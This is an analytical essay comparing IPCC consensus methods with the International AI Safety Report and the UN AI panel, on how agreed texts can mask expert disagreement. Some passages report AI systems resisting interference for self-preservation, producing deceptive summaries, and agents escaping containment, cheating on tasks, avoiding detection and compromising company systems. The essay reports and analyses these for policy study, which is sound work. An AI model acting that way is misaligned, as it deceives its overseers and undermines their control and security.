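# Scientific consensus reports as a basis for AI policy when experts disagree

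## How the IPCC reaches consensus, and what an agreed text can hide

In an assessment report, appointed experts review existing research for policymakers without doing new research or recommending a policy. Climate policy has drawn on such reports since 1990. Governments have since commissioned them on the risks of general-purpose AI (AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks). The best known are the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the reports of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. Commentators often compare both with the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

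A minister deciding on AI policy hears qualified researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology is, but receives one report issued in the name of many of them. How far the minister should rely on the report depends on what kind of agreement it represents. A consensus here is a statement that a group of experts accepts as its joint view, even if not every member would have written it. A false consensus is an agreed text that suggests more agreement or certainty than the experts or the evidence support. A false consensus is most likely under deep disagreement, where experts have seen the same evidence and still differ because they interpret it differently, use different models of the future or hold different values.

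The IPCC has been writing agreed texts for more than 35 years, and outsiders have studied both its methods and its mistakes.

### From outline to approved summary

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its 195 member governments take part in almost every stage of a report. Hughes describes how the IPCC produces one in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a paper for the designers of a similar body on antimicrobial resistance. Governments decide that they want a report, elect the bureau of experts who will lead it, and approve its outline. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate authors. The bureau picks from the nominees, and the governments confirm the list. The authors, who are unpaid, then assess the published literature chapter by chapter.

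Expert reviewers comment on a first draft. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft, which comes with a draft of the summary for policymakers. Governments comment in writing on the summary again before the final meeting. The authors must address all of these comments, according to the IPCC (2024) factsheet on review.

At that final meeting, government delegates go through the summary line by line with the scientists until they agree on every sentence. In 2021 this took from 26 July to 6 August (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 26 July*, 2021). The underlying chapters go through what the IPCC (2024) calls "acceptance", which involves no line-by-line discussion and signifies only that governments find the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced. After acceptance, authors may make substantive changes to the chapters only to bring them into line with the summary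 that governments agreed.

The scientists have a veto over amendments that governments propose. According to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*, authors decide whether each amendment is scientifically correct, which should stop delegates from adding false statements. The veto protects much less against deletion, and Hughes notes that bargaining over summaries has led to rewording and to the removal of sections. IPCC rules call for decisions by consensus. If delegates cannot agree, they explain their differing views and may ask for a record of them. In practice, Hughes writes, the need for consensus means that the text has to accommodate every strongly held objection that someone voices.

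### Words for probability

IPCC authors express uncertainty in calibrated language, a fixed set of terms for degrees of likelihood or confidence. On the likelihood scale, "virtually certain" means a probability above 99%, "very likely" above 90%, "likely" above 66%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. "Unlikely" means below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%.

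The IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood, on a scale from very low to very high, so a finding can be "likely" with only medium confidence. The confidence rating combines the amount, type and consistency of the evidence with the degree of agreement (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023, *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*). "Low confidence" may therefore mean that hardly anyone has studied the matter, or that many people have and they disagree, and readers cannot tell which from the label alone.

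Readers also misread the IPCC's probability terms. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences from the 2007 IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors meant, plus the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence. One group saw the words alone. Another could open the official table translating the terms into numbers at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, one the official range and the other a narrower one.

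When readers saw only the words, about 6% of the ranges they gave fell wholly within the official ones. Access to the table raised that to 13.5%. (Both figures exclude "more likely than not", a looser term that readers interpreted more accurately.) Readers tended to err towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of them took "very likely", in a sentence about past temperatures, to mean less than 70%. For "very unlikely", which should mean below 10%, the median estimate was 33% among readers who saw no numbers in the text and 17% among those who did. Across all terms, putting numbers in the text reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

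The volunteers came from around one American university and were not policymakers. Budescu and colleagues had also altered four of the sentences to get enough negative terms, which left some double negatives ("very unlikely that... will not continue"), though they found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term. In later samples, Budescu (2016) again found that the public placed IPCC statements much closer to 50% than the authors intended. The IPCC revised its guidance to authors partly because of the 2009 paper, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, whose writer had worked with Budescu's team. The IPCC's 2021 summary still mostly prints the words without numbers beside them.

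### Sea level in three reports

Better formatting can reduce the misreading of words. The 2007 projections of sea-level rise raise a harder problem, because the figures covered only what the authors felt able to include.

The IPCC's 2007 *Summary for Policymakers* includes a table of projected sea-level rise from 1980–1999 to 2090–2099 under six emissions scenarios. The range is 0.18 to 0.38 m for the lowest scenario and 0.26 to 0.59 m for the highest, hence the much-quoted "18 to 59 centimetres". The column heading reads "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

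Those changes happen when the glaciers that drain Greenland and Antarctica speed up. In early 2002, a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke apart within weeks, and the glaciers it had held back began to discharge ice faster. Ice-sheet models of the time did not capture the collapse or the shelf's role in holding back the glaciers. The IPCC included ice flow at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003 but left out any further acceleration, because the published literature offered no basis for including the full effects and there was "no consensus" on the size of the processes involved.

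The IPCC acknowledged the gap, writing that if the extra flow grew in step with global temperature, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 m, and that it could not exclude larger values or give an upper bound. The underlying chapter (IPCC, 2007) went further, stating that the ranges described the spread of model results, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and that the likelihood of the ranges could not be assessed. The chapter also reported that the known contributions to sea-level rise between 1961 and 2003 fell short of the observed rise by about 0.7 mm a year (give or take 0.7), which might mean that the projections were too low.

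Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) still objected in *The Limits of Consensus*, a short article in *Science*. They argued that pursuing consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then anchor on whatever numbers the summary contains (Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprinted the argument at length). On its face, the 2007 table showed less uncertainty and a lower upper bound than the 2001 report, just after observations had shown that the ice sheets were less predictable than the models implied. The summary also gave no figure for the West Antarctic Ice Sheet after 2100, although that ice could raise sea level by about 5 m. They wrote that other methods were available, including expert elicitation, which means asking experts individually for probabilities or judgements and reporting the spread of their answers.

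Solomon and colleagues, who had worked on the IPCC report, complained in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) of "several misleading statements" and pointed to the caveats in the summary's text. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that readers notice the numbers in a prominent table but often ignore the qualifications, and that people were citing the 59 cm maximum without them. Solomon and colleagues had a good case on the wording, since the exclusion was stated in the column heading. The IPCC chapter also attributed the narrower range largely to method, saying that the 2001 report would have had similar ranges if it had treated the uncertainties in the same way. But Oppenheimer's complaint was about what readers take from the report, and later evidence supports him on that point.

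That evidence comes from the next report, in 2013, which did include some rapid ice flow. Yale Climate Connections' *IPCC's new estimates for increased sea level rise* (2013) explained that this, along with better modelling of thermal expansion and melting, raised the projections. The report called its ranges "likely", meaning a probability of about two thirds. A caveat in the text and the tables warned that a collapse of the marine-based parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that had used these numbers without an IPCC author on the team. Four read the "likely" range as covering 90% of the probability, and none read it as intended. Four made some attempt to allow for extra Antarctic ice, but only one of them cited the caveat as its reason. Five is a small sample, but these readers were specialists who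 used the report in their work.

In 2021 the IPCC changed how it presented sea-level rise. It assembled several probability distributions, each based on a different treatment of the ice sheets, and drew envelopes around groups of them. At every percentile, an envelope runs from the lowest value in any of its distributions to the highest, so its width shows how far the methods disagree. One envelope, rated medium confidence, used two large sets of ice-sheet model results. Another, rated low confidence, added an expert elicitation and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. In the 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, the upper part of the low-confidence envelope appears as a dashed line high above the main projections.

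| Report | Projected rise by about 2100, bottom of lowest scenario to top of highest | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m, a model range with no stated likelihood | Further acceleration left out; caveats in heading and text |
| 2013 | 0.28–0.98 m, "likely" ranges | Partly included; Antarctic collapse could add several tenths of a metre |
| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m, "likely" ranges | Shown separately; a rise approaching 2 m "cannot be ruled out" (low confidence) |

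The rows are only roughly comparable because the scenarios and baseline years differ between reports, but the main range hardly moved between 2013 and 2021. The change was that readers of the summary could now see a minority possibility about twice as high, with a label indicating its standing. For 2300, under very high emissions, the model with collapsing ice cliffs gives 9.5 to 16.2 m and the others give 1.7 to 6.3 m. These ranges do not overlap, so an average of the two would represent neither view. Kopp and several of his co-authors helped to write the 2021 chapter, so they are not neutral judges of it, and they say that nobody yet knows whether the new format leads to better decisions.

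### How agreement misleads

The sea-level case is mainly one of omission, because authors leave out what they cannot quantify and readers take what remains as complete. Something similar happened earlier in ozone research. From 1974 onwards, researchers projected ozone loss from the chemistry of gases. Most discounted another class of reactions and left it out of nearly all their models. After the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered in 1985, those reactions turned out to be the missing cause. Oppenheimer and colleagues point out that some scientists had worried about them earlier, but the assessments generally played the worry down.

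Wording that everyone can accept can also mislead readers. Budescu and colleagues observe that verbal terms for probability help bridge disagreements among authors. An author who puts a probability at 70% and a colleague who puts it at 95% can both accept "likely" without changing their estimates, and the reader never learns that they differed by 25 percentage points. When every strong objection needs an answer, the group tends to settle on a sentence that nobody present minds very much, which may not be the one the evidence best supports.

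Social pressure is harder to document. Hughes finds that institutional affiliation and publication record shape how much authority an author has within a chapter team. A junior member might therefore let a senior colleague's favourite model pass. One line from the 2001 report looks suspicious in hindsight. It said it was "now widely agreed" that a major loss of grounded ice from West Antarctica was very unlikely in this century. In 2007, after a run of surprising observations, the IPCC declined to give any likelihood for future changes in ice discharge. Nobody has shown that pressure produced the 2001 sentence, but it did cite agreement to support a confidence that the next assessment withdrew.

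A panel whose members all come from one school of thought can agree quickly and sincerely, but outsiders learn very little from its agreement. IPCC rules require a balance of views, regions and sexes. Yet nearly all the technical support staff have historically worked at the institution of the co-chair from a developed country, and Hughes concludes that the scientific outlook and research networks of those institutions came to dominate the reports. The literature the IPCC reviews is skewed in the same way, with few data on some of the regions most exposed to climate change.

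### The case for writing one text anyway

Without a joint text, a minister would take advice from whichever expert suited the minister's plans, and the opposition would find another. Line-by-line approval makes this harder, because a government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as one professor's opinion. *The Politics of Approval* describes how sentences from the summary end up in ministers' speeches and shape negotiations at home and abroad. In *A Model at its Limits*, Bremer and Wagner (2025) interviewed nine IPCC contributors and concluded that reaching agreement with every participating government is arguably a greater achievement than surveying the knowledge. Nine people, most of them men based in Europe, are a small sample, and the interviewees also dwelt on how little action has followed from the agreement.

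Even Oppenheimer and colleagues accept that consensus was useful, and they credit the first IPCC report with helping to start the negotiations that produced the UN climate convention. They argued that by 2007 consensus was "no longer as critical to governments as a full exploration of uncertainty", because the basic science had won general credibility. By that reasoning, a joint statement is most useful in a young field where governments still doubt the basic science.

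Agreement among experts is also evidence in its own right, provided that they err independently. If eleven such experts each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If all eleven rely on the same model, they will be right or wrong together, and the figure falls back to 70%. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Oreskes asks how scientists who agree can know that they are not wrong. On the main points of climate science, the record is reassuring. IPCC reports from 1990 onwards projected warming of 0.15 to 0.3°C per decade for the years to 2005, and the IPCC's 2007 summary put the observed warming at about 0.2°C per decade. But the ice-sheet projections were not independent, because the models shared a blind spot that agreement among them could not reveal.

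For such questions, Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed short special reports by small groups, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts", with full consensus assessments no more than about once a decade. Teams that work separately can still share a blind spot, but if they produce different ranges, the minister at least learns that the question is open.

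## The International AI Safety Report: one text by experts who disagree

In November 2023, countries at the first AI Safety Summit, hosted by the United Kingdom at Bletchley Park, agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio has chaired the report since. The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January with 96. Two short "key updates" came out later in 2025, on capabilities in October and on safeguards in November. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February, with more than 100 contributors.

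Some of these people disagree sharply in public. The senior advisers to both full editions include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. In the first two editions, the experts wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The wording in the introduction to the 2026 edition is milder: contributors "differ on some points".

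### Who writes and who advises

A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, led by the Chair, two lead writers and the chapter leads. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to the senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but by 2025 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and OpenAI joined them in 2026.

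The writers have "full discretion" over the content, so no government can veto a sentence. This protects the text from the bargaining that has removed passages from IPCC summaries. But because governments don't approve the text line by line, a minister can disown any finding without consequence. The press release for the 2026 edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), described the report as "backed by" the advisory panel, but according to the report, the panel "provided technical feedback only".

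A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The Chair nevertheless has "ultimate responsibility". A name on the contributor list therefore shows that someone took part, but not which sentences that person accepts.

The panel also no longer includes a nominee from the United States. Thirty countries each nominated a member for the 2025 edition, and the US nominee worked at the Department of Commerce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries, with only the United States missing from the earlier group and no reason given. Because the panel only advises, the absence probably matters less for the report's content than for its standing in the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

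### Loss of control in three editions

Loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, is among the most disputed risks in the report. All three editions agree that the systems of their time could not cause it. They describe the dispute about future systems as follows.

| Edition | Likelihood of loss of control | Future progress in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
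| May 2024 | Some experts find it implausible, some likely, and some a "low-likelihood" risk that deserves attention because it is so severe | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid |
| January 2025 | The same three views, but the third is now a "modest-likelihood" risk | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid, with evidence for each |
| February 2026 | "Likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain" | May plateau, continue or accelerate; four scenarios and some numerical forecasts |

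The word "low" in the first edition became "modest" in the second. Neither edition ties its word to a range of probabilities, the way the IPCC does with its likelihood terms, so readers cannot tell whether the experts became more worried or an editor preferred a different word.

The 2025 executive summary included the three-way split. The loss-of-control paragraph in the 2026 executive summary omits it and says instead that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas. A minister who reads only the 2026 summary would miss how much the experts have disagreed. Calling a likelihood "uncertain" does not convey this disagreement, because the word would also apply if every expert had the same vague estimate.

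Even the three-way split does not show how many experts hold each view. The sentence would read the same if 90 of the 96 found loss of control implausible or if they divided evenly. A count would help only a little, because the contributors are not a random sample of the field, and the interim report warns that scientists' opinions cannot replace research on the risk.

The 2025 report does better when it sets out what the disagreement depends on. It separates the question of whether future systems will be able to undermine human control from the question of whether they would use that ability. On the first, it concludes that such capabilities are unlikely within several years unless progress is extremely rapid, in which case nobody can rule them out. Hinton and Narayanan could both accept that conclusion, and their dispute would then be about the speed of progress, which people can at least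 track.

On the second question, the 2025 report described mathematical models in which a capable system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid interference, because an overseer might stop it from reaching the goal. It quoted one researcher's example of a machine whose only aim is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". It also gave the main objection, which is that some of the key models assume a system is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training, whereas in practice developers influence what it learns.

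The experiments they cited also gave mixed results. In one study, people with little time rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations. But training with human feedback has greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive output. The International AI Safety Report 2026 added a third question, about where people deploy a system: how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can access and what it has permission to do.

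Experts who give very different probabilities may also be picturing different events, and might agree if someone specified the event. The 2025 edition covers "active" loss of control, in which a system works against its overseers, and "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop checking them. The possible consequences range from human extinction to something like computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

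### Why the experts differ

The interim report attributes much of the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI will advance, what societies will do to limit the risks, and how well those measures will work. More laboratory evidence about today's models would resolve little of this disagreement, because two of the three expectations concern how people will behave.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that experts may also disagree because some don't know the safety arguments. The 111 AI experts Field surveyed fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the coffee example. The least concerned respondents were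 also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments might make some of them worry more, but people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject, so the survey cannot show which came first.

### Ten experts and one number

Suppose five experts estimate a 0.1% chance that AI causes a particular disaster within ten years, and five others estimate 20%. A report could present their views in several ways.

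| Format | What the minister would read | What the minister would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Joint sentence | "The risk is uncertain but could be serious" | How large the risk might be, or that the experts split |
| Range | "Estimates run from 0.1% to 20%" | Whether the experts form two camps or spread out evenly |
| Unnamed positions | "Some experts think it very unlikely, others disagree" | How many hold each view, and what "very unlikely" means |
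| Named positions | Each camp's estimate, reasons and members | What members might have said in private |
| Minority statement | A joint text with a signed objection | How many others had doubts but did not write them down |
| Expert elicitation | Ten separate estimates, ideally with reasons | Which of them is right |

A report could also average the ten estimates, but the result would be a figure that none of the experts believes. The arithmetic mean is 10.05%, and the geometric mean (the tenth root of the estimates' product) is about 1.4%.

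The choice between the two means can decide a policy. Suppose the disaster would cost €50 billion and a €1 billion safeguard would prevent it completely. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is above 2%. The expected loss is about €5 billion with the arithmetic mean, so the minister should buy the safeguard, but only about €0.7 billion with the geometric mean, which is less than the safeguard costs.

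If the minister thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is correct for this calculation, because an even chance of 0.1% or 20% works out at 10.05%. The geometric mean is very sensitive to low estimates. If the five sceptics said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, it would drop from 1.4% to 0.14%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10%.

But even the arithmetic mean, 10%, doesn't give the minister enough information to work out the value of a study that could establish which camp is right. Without the study, the minister spends €1 billion on the safeguard. With it, there is an even chance of learning that the risk is only 0.1%, in which case the minister can skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss of €50 million. The expected cost falls to €525 million, so the study is worth up to €475 million, provided its answer arrives before any disaster.

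The International AI Safety Report has mostly described differing positions without naming who holds them. The interim edition also had a short chapter called "Differing views". Bengio and the secretariat had tried to reach consensus within the advisory panel, and they offered to note any differences that remained. The only entries came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. Seoighe found the tone "excessively negative" and feared it could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever people did, which would weaken the report's influence on policymakers. Seoighe also called it a significant omission that the report did not include human rights assessments as a way to reduce risks before deployment.

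The first complaint was about the overall impression rather than a particular finding. The next edition, in 2025, partly addresses it, though this may not have been a response to Seoighe. One of its key findings is a warning, under the heading "AI does not happen to us", that uncertainty can lead to fatalism. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no chapter of differing views. This is only weak evidence that every panel member was satisfied, especially as the writers were still reporting major disagreements in 2025.

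### Scenarios and forecasts

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues came closer to expert elicitation by drawing on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and including four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

In the first scenario, progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, and AI systems still need a lot of human help. In the second, progress slows, and systems are useful assistants but poor at learning new skills. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace, and systems in 2030 can do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates, and systems match or surpass people at cognitive work in general. The report treats all four as plausible and gives no probabilities. The scenarios therefore don't resolve the earlier disagreement about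 "slow, rapid or extremely rapid" progress, but a minister can use them to consider how a proposed law would work in each case.

In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. In scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%. Much of the remaining doubt therefore seems to be about whether AI will reach that point, which researchers can test. Averaging the two groups' estimates would have hidden this.

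Elicitation does not remove blind spots that experts share. According to the 2025 edition, AI progress on widely used tests has often exceeded experts' expectations. AI systems scored about 5% on MATH, a set of mathematical problems, when researchers released it in 2021, and 94.8% three years later.

### What the 2026 edition left out

The second full edition is also narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It also no longer has separate sections on the global divide in AI research or on market concentration. Bengio explains in the foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the narrower scope avoids duplicating other work, including the UN panel's.

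This is a reasonable division of labour, but it is unlikely to have reduced disagreement about the risks that remain. The 2025 report listed biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms already "well established". Without those topics, a larger share of the report covers questions on which there is little evidence.

The new scope does hide a disagreement about priorities. Some experts think governments should deal first with harms that people are suffering now, and others would start with dangers that could be much worse but may never occur. The 2025 edition put bias and loss of control in the same chapter, so a minister could compare the evidence for each. The 2026 edition partly makes the choice between these priorities for its readers. It still covers some present harms, such as fraud and sexual imagery made without consent, but Seoighe's request for more on human rights now falls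 largely to other bodies.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The 2025 edition describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared and some risks could by then be impossible to reduce. It gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

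The experts can all accept this description because it does not settle which mistake is worse. In the invented example, the five who put the risk at 0.1% would worry mainly about wasting €1 billion, and the five who put it at 20% would worry mainly about waiting too long. The 2025 International AI Safety Report mentions two approaches that may ease the dilemma. Some frameworks specify in advance which new evidence will trigger which safeguards. Others require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. While the evidence is unclear, a developer can release a model under the first approach but has to wait under the second.

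AI's rapid progress is a problem for the report as well as for its readers. Writing on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published in January, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a Chair's note admitting that "many experts, including myself" had until recently thought one of these results out of reach. He also told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. He could add the note within weeks because no government had to approve the wording. But the note did not change the assessments, so readers had to work out for themselves which ones o3 affected.

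The second edition also went out of date quickly. It covers evidence published before December 2025, and it found that models which showed the behaviours most relevant to loss of control in laboratory tests "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio described more serious events from "recent months". He said AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own. By then Bengio was also co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) notes, but he was speaking personally and much more bluntly than the February summary. The speech differs partly because Bengio no longer had to write for a hundred colleagues,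 and partly because of new evidence that a minister relying on the February report would not have had.

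## The United Nations panel on AI and the limits of the comparison with the IPCC

Calls for an "IPCC for AI" are older than either of the two AI reports. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and several others proposed an expert panel modelled on the climate body. A UN advisory group called for a similar body in September 2024. The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) described IPCC reports as "the last word on the issue of climate change", which hints at the appeal of the model.

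Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single body could handle the international assessment of these risks, because its aims would conflict. Governments are more likely to accept a report they helped to write, but their involvement slows the work and lets political interests into the text. Covering more topics keeps more countries interested but gives them more to disagree about. A report limited to peer-reviewed research misses the newest findings, many of which are held within companies.

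Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted two reports. Governments and scientists would spend several years writing one together at the UN, covering a broad range of subjects, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists, preferably working outside the UN, would write the other at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues warned the UN against a purely technical process led by scientists, because it might dilute the material on risk without gaining the political support that comes from involving governments.

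In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) considered the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis of the evidence, but thought that nobody was working to turn evidence into agreement. The paper suggested that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, could do this through a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. It proposed narrow topics, such as which tests of AI models regulators can trust.

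The surveys are the most useful part of this proposal. If opinions converge after a debate, some of the disagreement existed only because people had not heard each other's arguments. Disagreement that persists is probably deep, and better drafting will not remove it. NeurIPS would have its own credibility problem, though, since Bommasani concedes that it depends heavily on the AI industry for funding.

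### A panel that answers to no government

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. But when the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries were in favour and two, including the United States, were against. The panel includes two American scientists despite their country's vote. According to Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said the panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

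Panel members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report, plus thematic briefs on urgent matters. The resolution bars them from covering military uses of AI. Their findings need no UN review or approval, according to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

The UN thus combined a broad scope with a text controlled by scientists, which is roughly what Pouget and colleagues had advised against. The panel most closely resembles the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, rather than the IPCC, because governments comment on that committee's drafts without approving them. Pouget and colleagues also considered that model and thought it would suit AI less well. AI research moves much faster than radiation science, which is fairly stable. The panel also has to cover economics, while the radiation committee does not address the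 economic benefits of nuclear technology.

### Broad consensus, and what it leaves out

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. According to the disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the earlier UN AI Advisory Body, contains the same slip in almost the same sentence. The disclaimer is therefore largely boilerplate, and readers learn little from it about how the panel's 40 members reached agreement or how many had doubts. The 2024 version at least used the phrase "majority consensus", which implies that there was a minority.

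The panel gives seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up across an economy
- what will happen to jobs
- how much AI helps non-state groups to create biological or chemical weapons
- how much energy, water and other resources AI consumes over its life cycle
- the effects of the global supply chain behind AI
- whether existing governance measures work
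- how AI affects individuals and societies over time

Loss of control is missing from this list. Elsewhere in the Preliminary Report, the panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision) "grows significantly" as people give them more autonomy. Unlike the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report, the Preliminary Report does not set out how far experts disagree about this risk.

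The panel's members seem to have disagreed about which risks mattered most. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for former presidents of the General Assembly, reproduces a note attributed to Bengio. According to the note, most members were far more worried about present harms, inequality and concentrated power, and there was "pushback" against more hypothetical risks from members with ties to industry "but also from ordinary academics". The note included a prediction that the report would mention deception by AI systems but not loss of control as a plausible consequence. This is second-hand evidence from May, and the prediction had turned out wrong by July. Some members may have changed their minds or given way, but readers of the report cannot tell which.

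The panel handles disagreement among economists much better. It reports forecasts ranging from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to full automation, with output rising about tenfold and real wages falling sharply. It also draws on a large survey of experts, in which the median economist expected US productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year up to 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement was between experts considering the same AI scenario. The economic dispute is therefore mainly about how labour markets would respond, and better forecasts of AI progress would not settle it. A minister can act on that information, for instance by paying for better employment statistics.

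### Two months from incident to assessment

The panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It concerns an incident between May and July in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing bypassed restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the evaluation group METR and earlier research. It released the text unedited so that world leaders would have it at their annual meeting in New York.

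The panel's brief reported that experts disagree about loss of control over AI. According to the brief, as quoted by Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and no reliable estimate exists. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and made no recommendations.

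The press release is more dramatic than the brief. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. The press release omits that explanation and warns that agents may come out of training with "goals of their own", deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. It adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and quotes panel member Qinghua Lu as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards". It does keep the important caveat that the brief neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

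News outlets picked up the dramatic parts the same day. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) put the phrase in its headline. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, reported that the panel had "called" for new safeguards because "current firewalls" were unravelling, although the assessment made no recommendations. Readers of the IPCC's sea-level table overlooked caveats printed beside the numbers, but in this case the panel's own publicity had already omitted some of the caveats.

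Something similar had happened in July, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, in the press release for its first report. Gill described the findings as "independently verified", but the panel had reviewed existing research, which is not the same as checking it independently.

Governments have made only modest documented use of the July report. The panel released it to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the next annual report is due to inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027. The United Nations considered a format for the Dialogue in which panel members would open some of the discussions. Governments can attend these meetings without accepting any of the panel's findings. A law or budget that cited the panel would be better evidence of influence, but it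 is early to expect one because the first report came out only in July 2026.

### Where the comparison with climate science fails

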